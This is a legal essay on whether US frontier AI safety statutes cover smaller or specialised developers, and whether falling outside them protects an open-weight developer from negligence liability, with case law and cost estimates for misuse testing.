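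Evo 2's makers call it a foundation model, but a court would probably find that it doesn't meet the statutory definition, because it produces only genetic sequences and so wasn't designed for general output. The definition also requires broad training data and the ability to adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Evo 2 was trained on DNA from across the tree of life, which is broad data by a biologist's standards, and it can do many tasks within biology.

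The compute test also excludes Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model whose training took roughly 2×10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of the threshold. A specialised model can be very good at one thing without the compute that a general-purpose model needs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for this by setting its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2's training compute was about 20 times the lower figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

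All three state statutes count help with a biological weapon as a form of catastrophic risk, but only if a frontier model provides it. The European guidelines mainly cover models that generate language, images or video, so a DNA model would normally fall outside the EU's duties for general-purpose models too. The Federal Trade Commission has little authority over genuine non-profits.

That leaves federal criminal law, which prohibits developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helping a foreign state or organisation do so. It would apply to someone who used Evo 2 to build a weapon, but not to scientists who published the model for research. Of the five kinds of developer, a non-profit with a biology model has the fewest regulatory duties, though the harm someone could do with such a model may be among the worst.

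### The first year of high revenue

Because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing frontier developer can stay in the lower tier for more than a year after its sales reach an annual rate of $500 million. Suppose it sells $10 million in January and its sales grow by 20% a month. In September it sells $43 million, an annual rate of $516 million. But its revenue for the calendar year is only $396 million, so it isn't a large frontier developer in the following year either. If its revenue passes $500 million in that second year, it joins the upper tier on 1 January of the third, 16 months after its sales first reached the $500 million rate.

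During those 16 months, the developer could release several frontier models without a framework or a published risk assessment. EU duties would apply as soon as it placed a model on the EU market, regardless of its revenue. Consumer protection law would cover its advertising from the first sale.

It's hard to name a company in this position in late 2026, because private developers rarely publish both their annual revenue and their training compute. Press reports usually give annualised revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year and can be far above the figure the statutes use.

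The gap is temporary, and the look-back lets a company know on 1 January which tier it is in for the whole year. A test based on the latest quarter would cover a company sooner but could move it in and out of the upper tier several times. Legislators could keep the certainty and remove most of the delay by adding a second test, such as spending on the training run, which a developer knows before the run starts.

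### California's review of the definitions

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have issued any. In August, the state's page for tracking this report to the legislature, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the due date but no completed report. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public comments on the three definitions under review.

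SB 53 requires the department to consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, as well as input from academics, industry and the open-source community. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. These criteria count against capability tests, which are complicated and come too late. The existing definitions don't fully meet these criteria either, since outsiders often can't verify a private company's revenue or training compute.

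The review could clear up the question about modified models and shorten the look-back on revenue. It is less suited to covering Kimi K2.5 or Evo 2, because the department has to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at the frontier, and the three definitions it reviews don't include that of a foundation model. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a response to "scope creep", the concern that the law will cover too much as more developers cross the compute threshold.

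Any change to SB 53's definitions will need a new statute. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust them by regulation, but the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of that power among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

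Governor Newsom has meanwhile proposed going further. His 2026 announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, includes recommendations for state baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", along with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If "all" is meant literally, Company S and the Arc Institute would both have to comply. But UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, describes the same standards as binding major developers of advanced models. Standards limited to those developers could leave most of the gaps open.

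The recommendations would also cut the normal deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They are not yet binding. California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will have to decide whether to sign them.

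## Does falling outside the statutes protect a developer from a negligence claim?

Until legislators change the definitions, Company S has no duties under the frontier AI statutes. Suppose someone uses its open-weight model to cause the $200 million injury, and the victims sue S for skipping its $400,000 testing programme. S's lawyer will want to argue that legislators looked at AI developers, decided which ones needed rules, and left S out.

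No court appears to have ruled on this argument by December 2026, but it will probably fail. It mixes up three claims:

- a developer that complies with a frontier AI statute can't be negligent;
- a developer that the statute doesn't cover can't be negligent;
- a developer's exemption from the statute is some evidence that it acted reasonably.

S can't rely on compliance, because it had nothing to comply with. But courts have often decided whether compliance protects a defendant, and their decisions are a useful guide to whether exemption does. If a company can obey a safety statute and still be negligent, it would be strange if an exempt company could not be negligent. If exemption protected S, a judge could dismiss the case before a jury heard it, but if exemption is only evidence, the jury weighs it along with everything else.

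### Compliance is rarely a complete defence

Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, compliance with a relevant statute is evidence that a defendant wasn't negligent, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have taken further precautions. The one exception is that a defendant is never negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids. None of the three frontier AI statutes forbids a developer from testing its model more thoroughly.

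California judges take a similar view. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc* (1993), the California Supreme Court explained that courts generally dislike compliance as a defence because a safety statute normally sets a minimum for ordinary situations. California courts have held that meeting federal safety standards did not protect an aircraft maker or a car maker from claims of defective design. In a 1957 case about hair dye, the jury could treat compliance with federal labelling rules as one factor among others.

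The defence is even weaker for a large frontier developer, because it writes many of the rules it must follow. If compliance were a complete defence, a company could set its own standard of care by promising very little in its framework and keeping those promises.

The statutes contain some provisions that deem a developer compliant. In California, for example, a developer meets the transparency requirement if it publishes the required information inside a longer document. But these provisions concern only their statutes' own requirements, and none treats a compliant developer as having taken reasonable care towards people its model might injure.

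### The aspirin label case

*Ramirez* is still the best California precedent for S, because the court went on to let statutes limit what a manufacturer had to do.

In March 1986 a mother gave children's aspirin to her son, who was less than four months old and seemed to have a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that researchers had linked to aspirin. He was 8, blind and quadriplegic at the time of the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bilingual Warnings Rejected by Justices* (1993). The package carried a warning about the disease in English, but his mother could read only Spanish. The manufacturer, Plough, knew that Spanish speakers were an important part of its market and had advertised the aspirin to them in Spanish.

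Plough accepted that it had a duty to warn but disputed that the duty required a warning in Spanish. The Court of Appeal wanted a jury to decide whether an English label was reasonable, but the Supreme Court decided the point itself and ruled for Plough.

The court began from Justice Roger Traynor's 1943 principle that a safety statute sets the standard of care in a negligence case only if the court chooses to adopt it. Plaintiffs usually ask the court to adopt a statute so that they can show the defendant fell short of it. Here the defendant, Plough, asked the court to adopt the labelling rules as the most Plough had to do.

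The court agreed because regulators had already dealt with the issue in detail. Federal rules prescribed the subjects and even the wording of the warnings. They required English on drugs sold in the 50 states, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encouraged labels in other languages without requiring them. California had its own statute requiring English warnings. Its legislators had required translations of many other documents, including ballots, court summonses and notices of pesticide spraying, so they evidently could have required translated drug warnings too. The court also valued a uniform and predictable rule. Both sides agreed that people in the United States spoke more than 148 languages, and different juries might have disagreed about which ones belonged on a label.

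S's lawyer could argue that AI testing also needs a uniform rule from people with technical expertise. A jury may lack the knowledge to decide how a company with 40 staff should test a model for hacking ability, while a legislature can hold hearings and consult engineers. This concern is reasonable and might persuade a cautious judge to look closely at the victims' expert evidence.

More basically, the comparison fails because no frontier AI statute contains any standard for S's testing. The labelling rules covered Plough, and Plough obeyed them, so the court had a detailed standard to adopt. A judge who followed S's argument would instead be adopting a standard of no care at all.

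Even Plough didn't get that much protection, because it still had to warn its customers. The court rejected only the claim that it had to do so in Spanish. A Spanish warning would also have triggered a further federal requirement, since a label with any statement in a foreign language had to repeat all the required information in that language. S, by contrast, could have run its testing programme without taking on any further legal requirement.

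In *Ramirez*, the California Supreme Court also left open whether a manufacturer could be liable for foreign-language advertising that misleads customers. Three years later, in *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), it allowed a woman to sue the maker of a prescription drug for failing to warn of its dangers. The FDA regulates prescription drugs heavily too, so *Ramirez* did not make regulation a general defence.

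*Ramirez* might help a frontier developer if a victim sued it only for failing to report an incident involving one of its smaller models. SB 53 encourages these reports but doesn't require them, much as the FDA encouraged Spanish labels, so a judge could hold that the legislature had already decided to make them optional. This wouldn't affect a claim about careless testing or a careless release.

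### Leaving a company off the list

S wants the court to infer that because legislators named large frontier developers, they meant to leave everyone else alone. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that expressing one thing excludes others.

Courts use this canon to work out what a statute covers. It is a good reason to conclude that S needn't publish a framework under SB 53, but not that S may be careless, because the duty of care doesn't come from SB 53. Federal workplace rules, for example, excuse most employers with ten or fewer employees from keeping routine injury records. If a badly mounted shelf in a nine-person shop falls on a customer, the shop can't cite that exemption as a defense.

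Applying the canon to these statutes also produces implausible results. New York's legislators wrote that nothing in the RAISE Act stops a large frontier developer from blaming somebody else for an injury. Under the canon, this would mean the act does stop a small developer from doing so.

A defendant who relies on the canon must also overcome the courts' presumption that legislators leave the common law alone unless they clearly show otherwise. California's general duty of care is in a statute, section 1714 of the Civil Code, so S's lawyer would have to argue that SB 53 implicitly repealed part of it. Courts are also reluctant to find such a repeal unless the two statutes can't operate together. SB 53 and section 1714 can easily operate together, because a company can be free to keep its safety plans private and still have to take reasonable care.

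The California Supreme Court made exceptions to section 1714 hard to obtain in *Rowland v. Christian*, and it applied that rule in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011). A truck driver for the supermarket company Ralphs had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, in an area marked for emergency parking only. Adelelmo Cabral died when his pickup veered off the road and hit the truck at high speed. A jury put 90% of the fault on Cabral and 10% on the driver, and Cabral's widow received about $475,000. The Court of Appeal took the award away, holding that Ralphs had owed Cabral no duty, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision.

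Before making an exception to section 1714, the court held, judges have to consider a whole category of conduct, using the factors from *Rowland*:

- how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury, and how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it;
- how blameworthy the conduct was, and whether a duty would help prevent future harm;
- the burden on the defendant, the consequences for the community, and the availability and cost of insurance.

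The particular facts mostly matter later, when the jury decides whether the defendant was careless. The court treated the rule allowing emergency parking in that area as one of those facts, so the rule didn't affect whether the driver owed a duty.

S can win on this ground only if a judge exempts every model outside SB 53 from section 1714. Some of the *Rowland* factors favour S. An attacker's decision comes between S's release of the model and the injury, which makes the connection less close. But the same is true when somebody misuses a model that SB 53 covers, so it isn't a reason to treat models outside the statute differently.

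The category would also extend well beyond small companies. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with fewer than 10^26 operations. On S's argument, OpenAI would then owe nobody reasonable care in releasing GPT-5 but would owe it in releasing a slightly larger model. SB 53 would also have made every exempt developer less accountable when it took effect. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended either result in a safety statute.

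### When a regulator decides not to act

S's lawyer might argue that legislators left out smaller companies on purpose, since the California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening them. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered a deliberate decision not to regulate.

Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat in 1995, and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker in Illinois, arguing that the engine should have had a propeller guard. The US Coast Guard had studied such guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. The Illinois courts dismissed the suit because they thought federal law barred it.

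The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Coast Guard had decided that the evidence didn't justify a national requirement, partly because no available guard suited every boat. It hadn't decided that engines should go without guards or that states must not require them, so a jury could still find that this engine should have had one. The federal boating statute also contained a savings clause, a provision stating that a statute leaves other duties or remedies in place.

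*Sprietsma* concerns whether federal law displaces state law, so it doesn't bind a court interpreting SB 53. It is still a persuasive answer to S's argument. The Coast Guard had investigated the precaution that the victim's husband said was missing, and its decision not to require that precaution didn't block the suit. No legislature appears to have investigated S's testing programme.

The result can be different if regulators deliberately preserve a choice. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car with no driver's airbag because federal regulators had wanted manufacturers to try a mixture of safety devices while airbags were phased in. Holding manufacturers liable for not installing airbags at once would have undermined that plan. California has no comparable plan that depends on letting small developers skip misuse tests.

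### What the three statutes preserve

All three frontier AI statutes contain savings clauses, which further weaken S's argument. The table shows where these clauses appear and lists other provisions that affect the argument.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings clause | Section 5(c) of the act | Section 1424 | Section 30 |
| Can victims sue for a breach of the statute itself? | No express statement, but only the attorney general can recover the civil penalty | No right created | No right created |
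| Legislative finding about due care | Yes | Yes | No findings |
| Legislative findings about smaller companies | Yes | No | No findings |
| Local regulation | Overrides city and county rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, if adopted since 2025 | No provision | Reserves regulation of frontier models to the state |

California's savings clause is easy to miss because the Legislature put it at the end of the act, not in the Business and Professions Code with the rest of the chapter. In the code, only a short provision about falls in the value of shares follows the penalty section, 22757.15. The savings clause still has the force of law, even though it doesn't appear in any code.

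The three clauses have nearly the same wording. The statutory duties are cumulative with duties under other law, don't relieve "any party" of those other duties, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Legislators could have preserved only the other duties of frontier developers, but the phrase "any party" also fits a company outside the statute, such as S.

When the statutes were passed, no appeals court had ruled that AI developers owed a duty of care, so S's lawyer could argue that there was no right under "existing law" for the clause to protect. That would be a poor argument in California, where section 1714 applies to new activities without a court having to approve each one. It is better in New York, where courts are more willing to hold that no duty exists.

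Where a savings clause applies, it preserves a duty that other law imposes but doesn't create one. The victims would still have to prove every element of negligence. The clause also doesn't prevent a judge from consulting the statute when deciding how much care is reasonable.

The provisions on local regulation also suggest that legislators knew how to displace other law when they wanted to. California's provision names rules adopted by cities, counties and other local bodies, but not negligence law. Illinois made regulation of frontier models an exclusive function of the state, but that doesn't exclude negligence claims in its courts, which are part of the state. If expressing one thing excludes others, as S argues, California's decision to name only local rules would imply that it left negligence law in place.

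### Does Illinois rule out civil liability?

Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that amendments to the Illinois bill would "clarify that no civil liability is created". A developer might take this to mean that people in Illinois can't sue over harm from AI. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* similarly described an amendment as stating that the bill doesn't give private citizens a way to sue.

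The enacted text is narrower. The Illinois General Assembly wrote that nothing in the act establishes a private right of action "associated with violations of this Act", meaning a person's right to sue under the statute. The act does create one kind of civil liability, since the attorney general can recover penalties of up to $3 million. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* is therefore more accurate than the phrase about civil liability.

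Suppose a large frontier developer fails to publish its framework. Someone in Chicago can't sue for that failure alone, even if it made them anxious or hid information they wanted. But if the company's careless release of a model injures them, they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. That right exists without SB 315, and section 30 preserves it. Whether the missing framework would help them prove carelessness depends partly on the rules about negligence per se.

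The provision has even less effect on S. SB 315 imposes no duties on S, so S can't violate it, and no suit against S can be associated with a violation.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains almost the same provision. Its next subdivision preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused an "alleged harm, injury or damage". The attorney general can sue for penalties without showing that anybody was hurt, so that subdivision would have little use unless legislators expected injured people to sue as well.

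### What California's findings add

SB 53's findings support both sides. S's lawyer would point out that finding (n) refers to danger from smaller companies' models only "in the future", when "additional legislation" may be needed. On that reading, such models weren't dangerous yet, and if they became dangerous, the legislature rather than the courts should deal with them.

The victims' reading of the finding is better. In it, the Legislature warned the whole industry in September 2025 that smaller models could become dangerous, which makes it harder for a company that releases one later to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The "additional legislation" would extend SB 53's duties to companies it doesn't yet cover, and nothing in the finding suspends existing law until that legislation passes.

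Finding (n) also concerns only catastrophic risk. The injury S's model caused might involve $200 million in property damage and no deaths, far below the statutory definition. A court could learn very little about the risk of an injury that size from a finding that smaller models didn't yet threaten catastrophe.

In finding (p) of SB 53, legislators said that the act was meant to make developers more open, but that safety would also depend "in part on frontier developers taking due care". This implies that transparency isn't enough and that something else must ensure due care. The act contains no general duty of care, but negligence law does and is the most obvious way to enforce one.

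This finding is most useful against a company above 10^26 operations with less than $500 million in revenue. The legislature expected due care from such a company as a frontier developer, even though it didn't require the company to write a framework. S isn't a frontier developer, and its lawyer would point out that the finding doesn't mention companies like S. But the legislature wrote that safety depends "in part" on frontier developers, which doesn't rule out expecting care from others. New York's findings include almost the same sentence about due care.

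Findings don't impose duties, so the victims couldn't win by citing finding (p) alone. But they can use it to answer S's exemption argument, because that argument depends entirely on what legislators intended.

### Exemption as evidence of reasonable care

The modest claim, that exemption is some evidence of reasonable conduct, is harder to dismiss, but the evidence is weak.

The jury can't infer anything about what S did from its exemption. If 60 of every 100 developers below the compute threshold test their models for misuse, the odds that S tested are 60 to 40. All 100 are exempt, so learning that S is exempt doesn't change those odds.

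S's lawyer would reply that exemption bears instead on how much care a small company should take. That would be a good point if legislators had compared the cost of misuse testing with its benefits and found that small companies needn't do it. After *Sprietsma*, for example, the engine maker could still have asked a jury to consider why the Coast Guard, which had studied propeller guards, hadn't required them. The Coast Guard's reasons might have been convincing.

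In the frontier AI statutes, legislators excused companies below the revenue threshold from publishing frameworks, summarising risk assessments and, in Illinois, paying for audits. A company could reasonably go without a public framework and still need to find out whether its model helped people attack hospitals. They also added the revenue test because they worried about overburdening start-ups, so falling below it is poor evidence that a start-up's model is safe.

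Exemption is weaker evidence than compliance. A large developer that has followed a detailed framework can show the jury the tests it ran and the safeguards it added, while S can show only that no frontier AI statute required it to do anything. A judge could exclude even that under section 352 of the California Evidence Code if the risk of misleading jurors substantially outweighed its probative value. Some jurors might well assume that "exempt from the AI safety law" meant exempt from liability.

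### What Company S could argue in each state

In California, S's lawyer could ask the judge to recognise an exception to section 1714 for developers outside SB 53, but *Cabral* and the savings clause make that argument very weak. The lawyer could then concede that S owed a duty and use *Ramirez* to argue that the legislature had set the standard of care. That argument is slightly better, since *Ramirez* lets a judge settle the standard without a jury, but it would probably fail because the legislature set no standard for S.

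S would do better with a narrower request. If the victims also claimed that S should have published a safety framework or hired an outside auditor, the lawyer could argue that legislators had considered those measures and imposed them only on much larger companies. A judge might agree that S didn't have to take those steps, but the claim about the $400,000 testing programme would still go ahead.

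In Illinois, the $500 million threshold in SB 315 would give S only a weak argument against a duty of care. The duty factors include the burden on the defendant, and S's lawyer could cite the threshold as a sign that the state cares about burdens on small companies. But the General Assembly didn't explain the threshold in any findings, and the burden at issue is the cost of the testing, not the cost of complying with SB 315. The testing programme would have cost 1.3% of S's annual revenue and prevented $1 million in expected harm. The savings clause would again make it difficult to treat the exemption as a decision about negligence law.

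S has its best chance of avoiding a trial in New York, though either side could win there. S's lawyer could rely on *Hamilton v. Beretta*, the handgun case. Like the gun makers, S supplied something that a stranger misused, and New York courts would worry that a duty to everyone the model might injure would create unlimited liability. The victims would answer that *Hamilton* was about how the companies sold their guns, whereas S controlled the design of its model and could have tested it before release.

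New York's repeal of the safeguards duty in the December 2025 version of the RAISE Act would add very little to the lawyer's case, because the duty applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, and S had spent about $42 million. The savings clause wouldn't defeat the *Hamilton* argument, since it can't preserve a duty that New York law never imposed. But S could make the same argument if the RAISE Act didn't exist, and so could the largest developers, which the act covers.

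## What care would a court expect from a smaller developer?

If Company S can't rely on its exemption, a jury has to decide whether it took reasonable care. S's lawyer can then argue, more modestly, that nobody should expect 40 people to test a model as thoroughly as Google does. Courts accept part of this argument. They ignore how rich or clever the defendant is, but they consider what a precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent.

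### Doing your best is not enough

The classic English case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a hay rick near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. Badly stacked hay can heat up until it catches fire, and people warned Menlove repeatedly over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, but this may have made things worse. The rick caught fire and the cottages burned down.

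Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, since he wasn't to blame for lacking the highest intelligence. The court disagreed. Chief Justice Tindal said that such a rule would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The jury had to compare Menlove with a person of ordinary prudence, whatever his own abilities.

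*Vaughan* concerned intelligence, but American courts generally treat a lack of money the same way. S couldn't defend itself by showing that it had only $300,000 in the bank when the testing programme cost $400,000. If it could, people would have less protection from a poor company than from a rich one, and a company could lower its standard of care by paying its cash out to shareholders. S could also have chosen not to release the model, which would have required no cash.

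Ignoring wealth can also help a rich defendant. Under the Hand formula, a company with $100 billion in revenue isn't negligent if it skips a $2 million precaution that would have prevented only $1 million in expected harm.

### How size can still matter

A developer's size can change what a precaution costs. A large developer already employs security researchers and biologists, so testing one more model may cost it fairly little. S might have to pay outside specialists for the same work. The higher price counts as part of the burden, but S's difficulty in raising the money doesn't.

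The same test can also prevent more harm at a company with more users, but this helps S's defense less than it might seem, because the victims are strangers whom an attacker chose rather than S's users.

A third difference is knowledge. *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* quotes the rule in section 12 of the Third Restatement, under which a jury takes account of any skills or knowledge a defendant has beyond those of most people. Suppose a large developer discovers that a common training method makes models much better at writing malware and keeps the finding secret. A jury could expect that developer to act on the finding, but could not expect S to do so.

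Above-average skill or knowledge can raise the standard of care, but a lack of skill doesn't lower it. S's engineers know far more about AI than most people, and if one of them used to run misuse tests at a leading laboratory, the victims could cite that experience against S.

The California Legislature's finding about due care in SB 53 likewise ties the care expected of frontier developers to "the scale of the foreseeable risks" and does not mention revenue.

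### What happened to the lower standard for village doctors

Courts once applied a lower standard to some people who worked on a small scale. *Small v. Howard* (1880) concerned a doctor in a country town of 2,500 who had treated a severe wound. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that he needed only the skill of ordinary doctors in similar places, because a village doctor had few chances to practise difficult surgery. But he still had to refer a patient to a better surgeon if he wasn't qualified to treat the case.

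The same court overruled that decision in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anaesthetist in New Bedford had given a woman eight milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic during childbirth, and she later complained of lasting numbness and weakness in one leg. Some medical witnesses said the right dose was five milligrams or less, but eight was customary in New Bedford. The trial judge told the jurors to judge the anaesthetist by New Bedford's standard if the city's doctors were "fifty percent inferior" to Boston's.

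The Supreme Judicial Court thought this took the old rule to an absurd conclusion. New Bedford had 100,000 people and was only about 50 miles from Boston, and the defendant was a specialist. He had to show the skill of an average member of his specialty, although the jury could consider the medical resources available to him as one factor.

In *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985), which concerned a surgeon's care of a patient after an abdominal operation, the Mississippi Supreme Court expected the same minimum knowledge and judgement from doctors in a given field everywhere in the country, but not the same equipment. It wouldn't blame a rural doctor for failing to perform a CAT scan if no scanner was reasonably available. If a bigger hospital had better equipment, a court should consider whether the patient could safely travel there and whether the benefit would justify the expense.

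This distinction fits AI developers quite well. S's engineers can read published research on misuse testing as easily as Google's can, so S couldn't claim not to know that users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. It could more reasonably say that it lacked a secure biology laboratory and access to the classified information that some tests of nuclear risks require.

The surgeon in *Hall* also complained about the quality of the nurses at his hospital. The court answered that this only increased his responsibility, because a surgeon who knows his staff are weak must give them clearer instructions. If S knew its only safety engineer was inexperienced, it had a reason to get help or delay the release.

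In one respect, S deserves less allowance than a village doctor. The doctor's patient may have nobody else to turn to, and limited treatment may be better than none. Nobody needed S's model that urgently, and the people it injured never chose to deal with S.

S's position is better in another respect. The Mississippi court could apply a national standard because doctors take similar courses and specialists must meet uniform certification requirements. AI developers have no licence or agreed curriculum, so S's experts would find it easier to dispute what competent testing involves.

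### When breaking a statute proves negligence

The victims of a large frontier developer may be able to avoid much of this argument through negligence per se. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a defendant is negligent if, without excuse, it breaks a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that followed, and the victim belongs to the class of people the statute was designed to protect. Section 15 accepts several excuses, including that the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply.

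Most states follow some version of this rule. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, while Illinois courts treat it as evidence of negligence.

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test whether each of its frontier models can help people make biological weapons. It skips the test for one model, and an attacker uses that model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. The developer has broken SB 53, which requires it to comply with its own framework. The victims' families would argue that legislators created this duty to prevent such attacks. The developer would answer that the Legislature described its aim as "more transparency" and let only the attorney general recover penalties.

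No court appears to have ruled on this. The families' argument seems stronger in this example, because complying with the framework directly affects safety. It would be weaker if the attack had injured only ten people, since the statute defines catastrophic risk as harm on a much larger scale. If the developer had only forgotten to list a model's languages in its transparency report, the violation would have been unrelated to the injury.

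A judge might also hesitate to treat every broken promise as negligence per se because developers write these promises themselves, and such a rule would give them a reason to promise less. If a broken promise were only evidence of negligence, the jury could weigh it against everything else the company did, and that problem would be smaller.

A frontier developer below SB 53's revenue threshold can still violate the statute by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It wouldn't face a civil penalty under the statute, but a victim who relied on the statement could argue that the violation was negligence per se.

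S hasn't broken any frontier AI statute, so its victims can't use these statutes in this way. The victims would have to show that S broke some other safety law, or prove carelessness with ordinary evidence.

### Do large developers' frameworks show what S should have done?

Some of that ordinary evidence could come from other companies. The radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done. S's victims could offer the frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and argue that S should have run tests like those the documents describe.

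Learned Hand considered this kind of evidence 15 years before his formula, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Four other tows took shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because they had received a weather forecast. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radio receivers. They carried on, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey.

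Only one line provided its tugs with radios at the time, but Hand still held the owner of the two tugs liable. A suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well and would have given the captains two forecasts a day. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Since some people in the business had thought radios necessary, the court could say they were right.

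Hand also considered a federal statute on ships' radios, but concluded that it had no bearing on the case because it required transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for getting news. A judge could treat SB 53 similarly, because its rules about publishing documents don't settle which tests a careful developer would run.

*The T.J. Hooper* was a shipping case, but courts have cited it in many kinds of negligence suit. Section 13 of the Third Restatement, quoted in Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, takes a similar approach. Following a custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from one in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence. Neither is conclusive, so a jury can still find a defendant who followed custom negligent.

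Medicine has traditionally been an exception, because professional custom set the standard there, but that is changing. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that in 2024 the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, adopted a "reasonable physician" standard that custom informs but doesn't determine. S therefore couldn't win merely by proving that most small developers release their models untested.

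Section 13 refers to the custom of the community or of "others in like circumstances", and S and its victims would disagree about whether those others include large developers.

The victims would say that they are, because S also releases a general-purpose model that strangers can misuse. They could cite finding (l) of SB 53, in which the Legislature called the creation, use and publication of frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. S could also copy published tests, which costs much less than devising its own. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* suggests that customers, investors and buyers of companies will come to expect risk assessments, so start-ups may adopt them without a legal duty. If many did, S could no longer argue that only large companies do such testing.

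S would answer that OpenAI wrote its framework for stronger models, which it runs on its own servers for hundreds of millions of users. The California Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators deliberately limited the framework duty to large frontier developers. The statute also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, so S may not be able to copy the most useful details.

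*Brune* gives S some support. The anaesthetic's manufacturer had recommended two to five milligrams, and the patient wanted the judge to tell the jury that ignoring this recommendation was evidence of negligence. One anaesthetist testified that the manufacturer had meant its brochure for physicians, not anaesthetists. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the judge had rightly refused, because the brochure was only a recommendation and the experts disagreed about it. S could similarly argue that a large developer's framework is guidance for someone else.

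Companies that adopt a precaution voluntarily presumably think it's worth the cost, but when the law requires it, they may only want to avoid a penalty. Because SB 53 requires large developers to have frameworks, having one is weak evidence that they think it's worthwhile. The tests they choose are better evidence of their judgment, because the statute leaves that choice to them.

A judge would probably let the jury hear about tests that suit an open-weight model of S's capability, especially if several developers had chosen them independently. Evidence about a large company's safety committees or internal reporting lines would be much less useful. The victims' strongest argument is likely to be that the precaution was cheap and effective, the same argument that succeeded in *The T.J. Hooper*.

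### What Company S could have tested, and at what price

A company with 40 staff could run several useful misuse tests in 2026. Public figures for the cost of these tests are scarce, so the table divides S's $400,000 programme using assumed prices, including $25,000 a month for an engineer.

| Work | What S would learn | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put public question sets on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking to the model | Whether it has hazardous knowledge | $30,000: one engineer for a month, plus $5,000 of computing |
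| Run simulated attacks on computer networks | How far it can get without human help | $60,000: two engineer-months, plus $10,000 of computing |
| Retrain the model to remove its refusals, then repeat both tests | What an attacker could do after downloading it | $70,000: two engineer-months, plus $20,000 of computing |
| Hire outside biology and security specialists to try to misuse it | Which dangers S's own staff missed | $120,000 |
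| Add safeguards and test again | Whether the safeguards work, and whether releasing the weights is sensible | $120,000: four engineer-months, plus $20,000 of computing |

Staff and specialists account for most of the total. One of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. The third test matters most for an open-weight model, because a determined attacker can remove the model's refusals.

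S couldn't easily run some tests itself, such as a laboratory trial with hundreds of beginners to find out whether they do better at biology with the model's help. Under the reasoning in *Hall*, a jury might not blame S for lacking a suitable laboratory, but it could ask whether S should have paid someone else to do the work.

Now suppose the only programme that would cut the chance of the $200 million injury from 0.8% to 0.3% costs $2 million. The expected saving is still $1 million, so S isn't careless under the Hand formula if it skips the whole programme.

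The victims could then argue that S should have run part of the programme. If $300,000 of testing would have cut the chance of injury from 0.8% to 0.6%, it would have prevented $400,000 of harm on average, and S was careless to skip it. But that testing would have prevented only one in four such injuries, so on those figures alone the victims couldn't prove that S's carelessness caused their injuries. They would need a cheaper set of tests that cut the chance below 0.4%, or specific evidence that the missing tests would have revealed what the attacker used.

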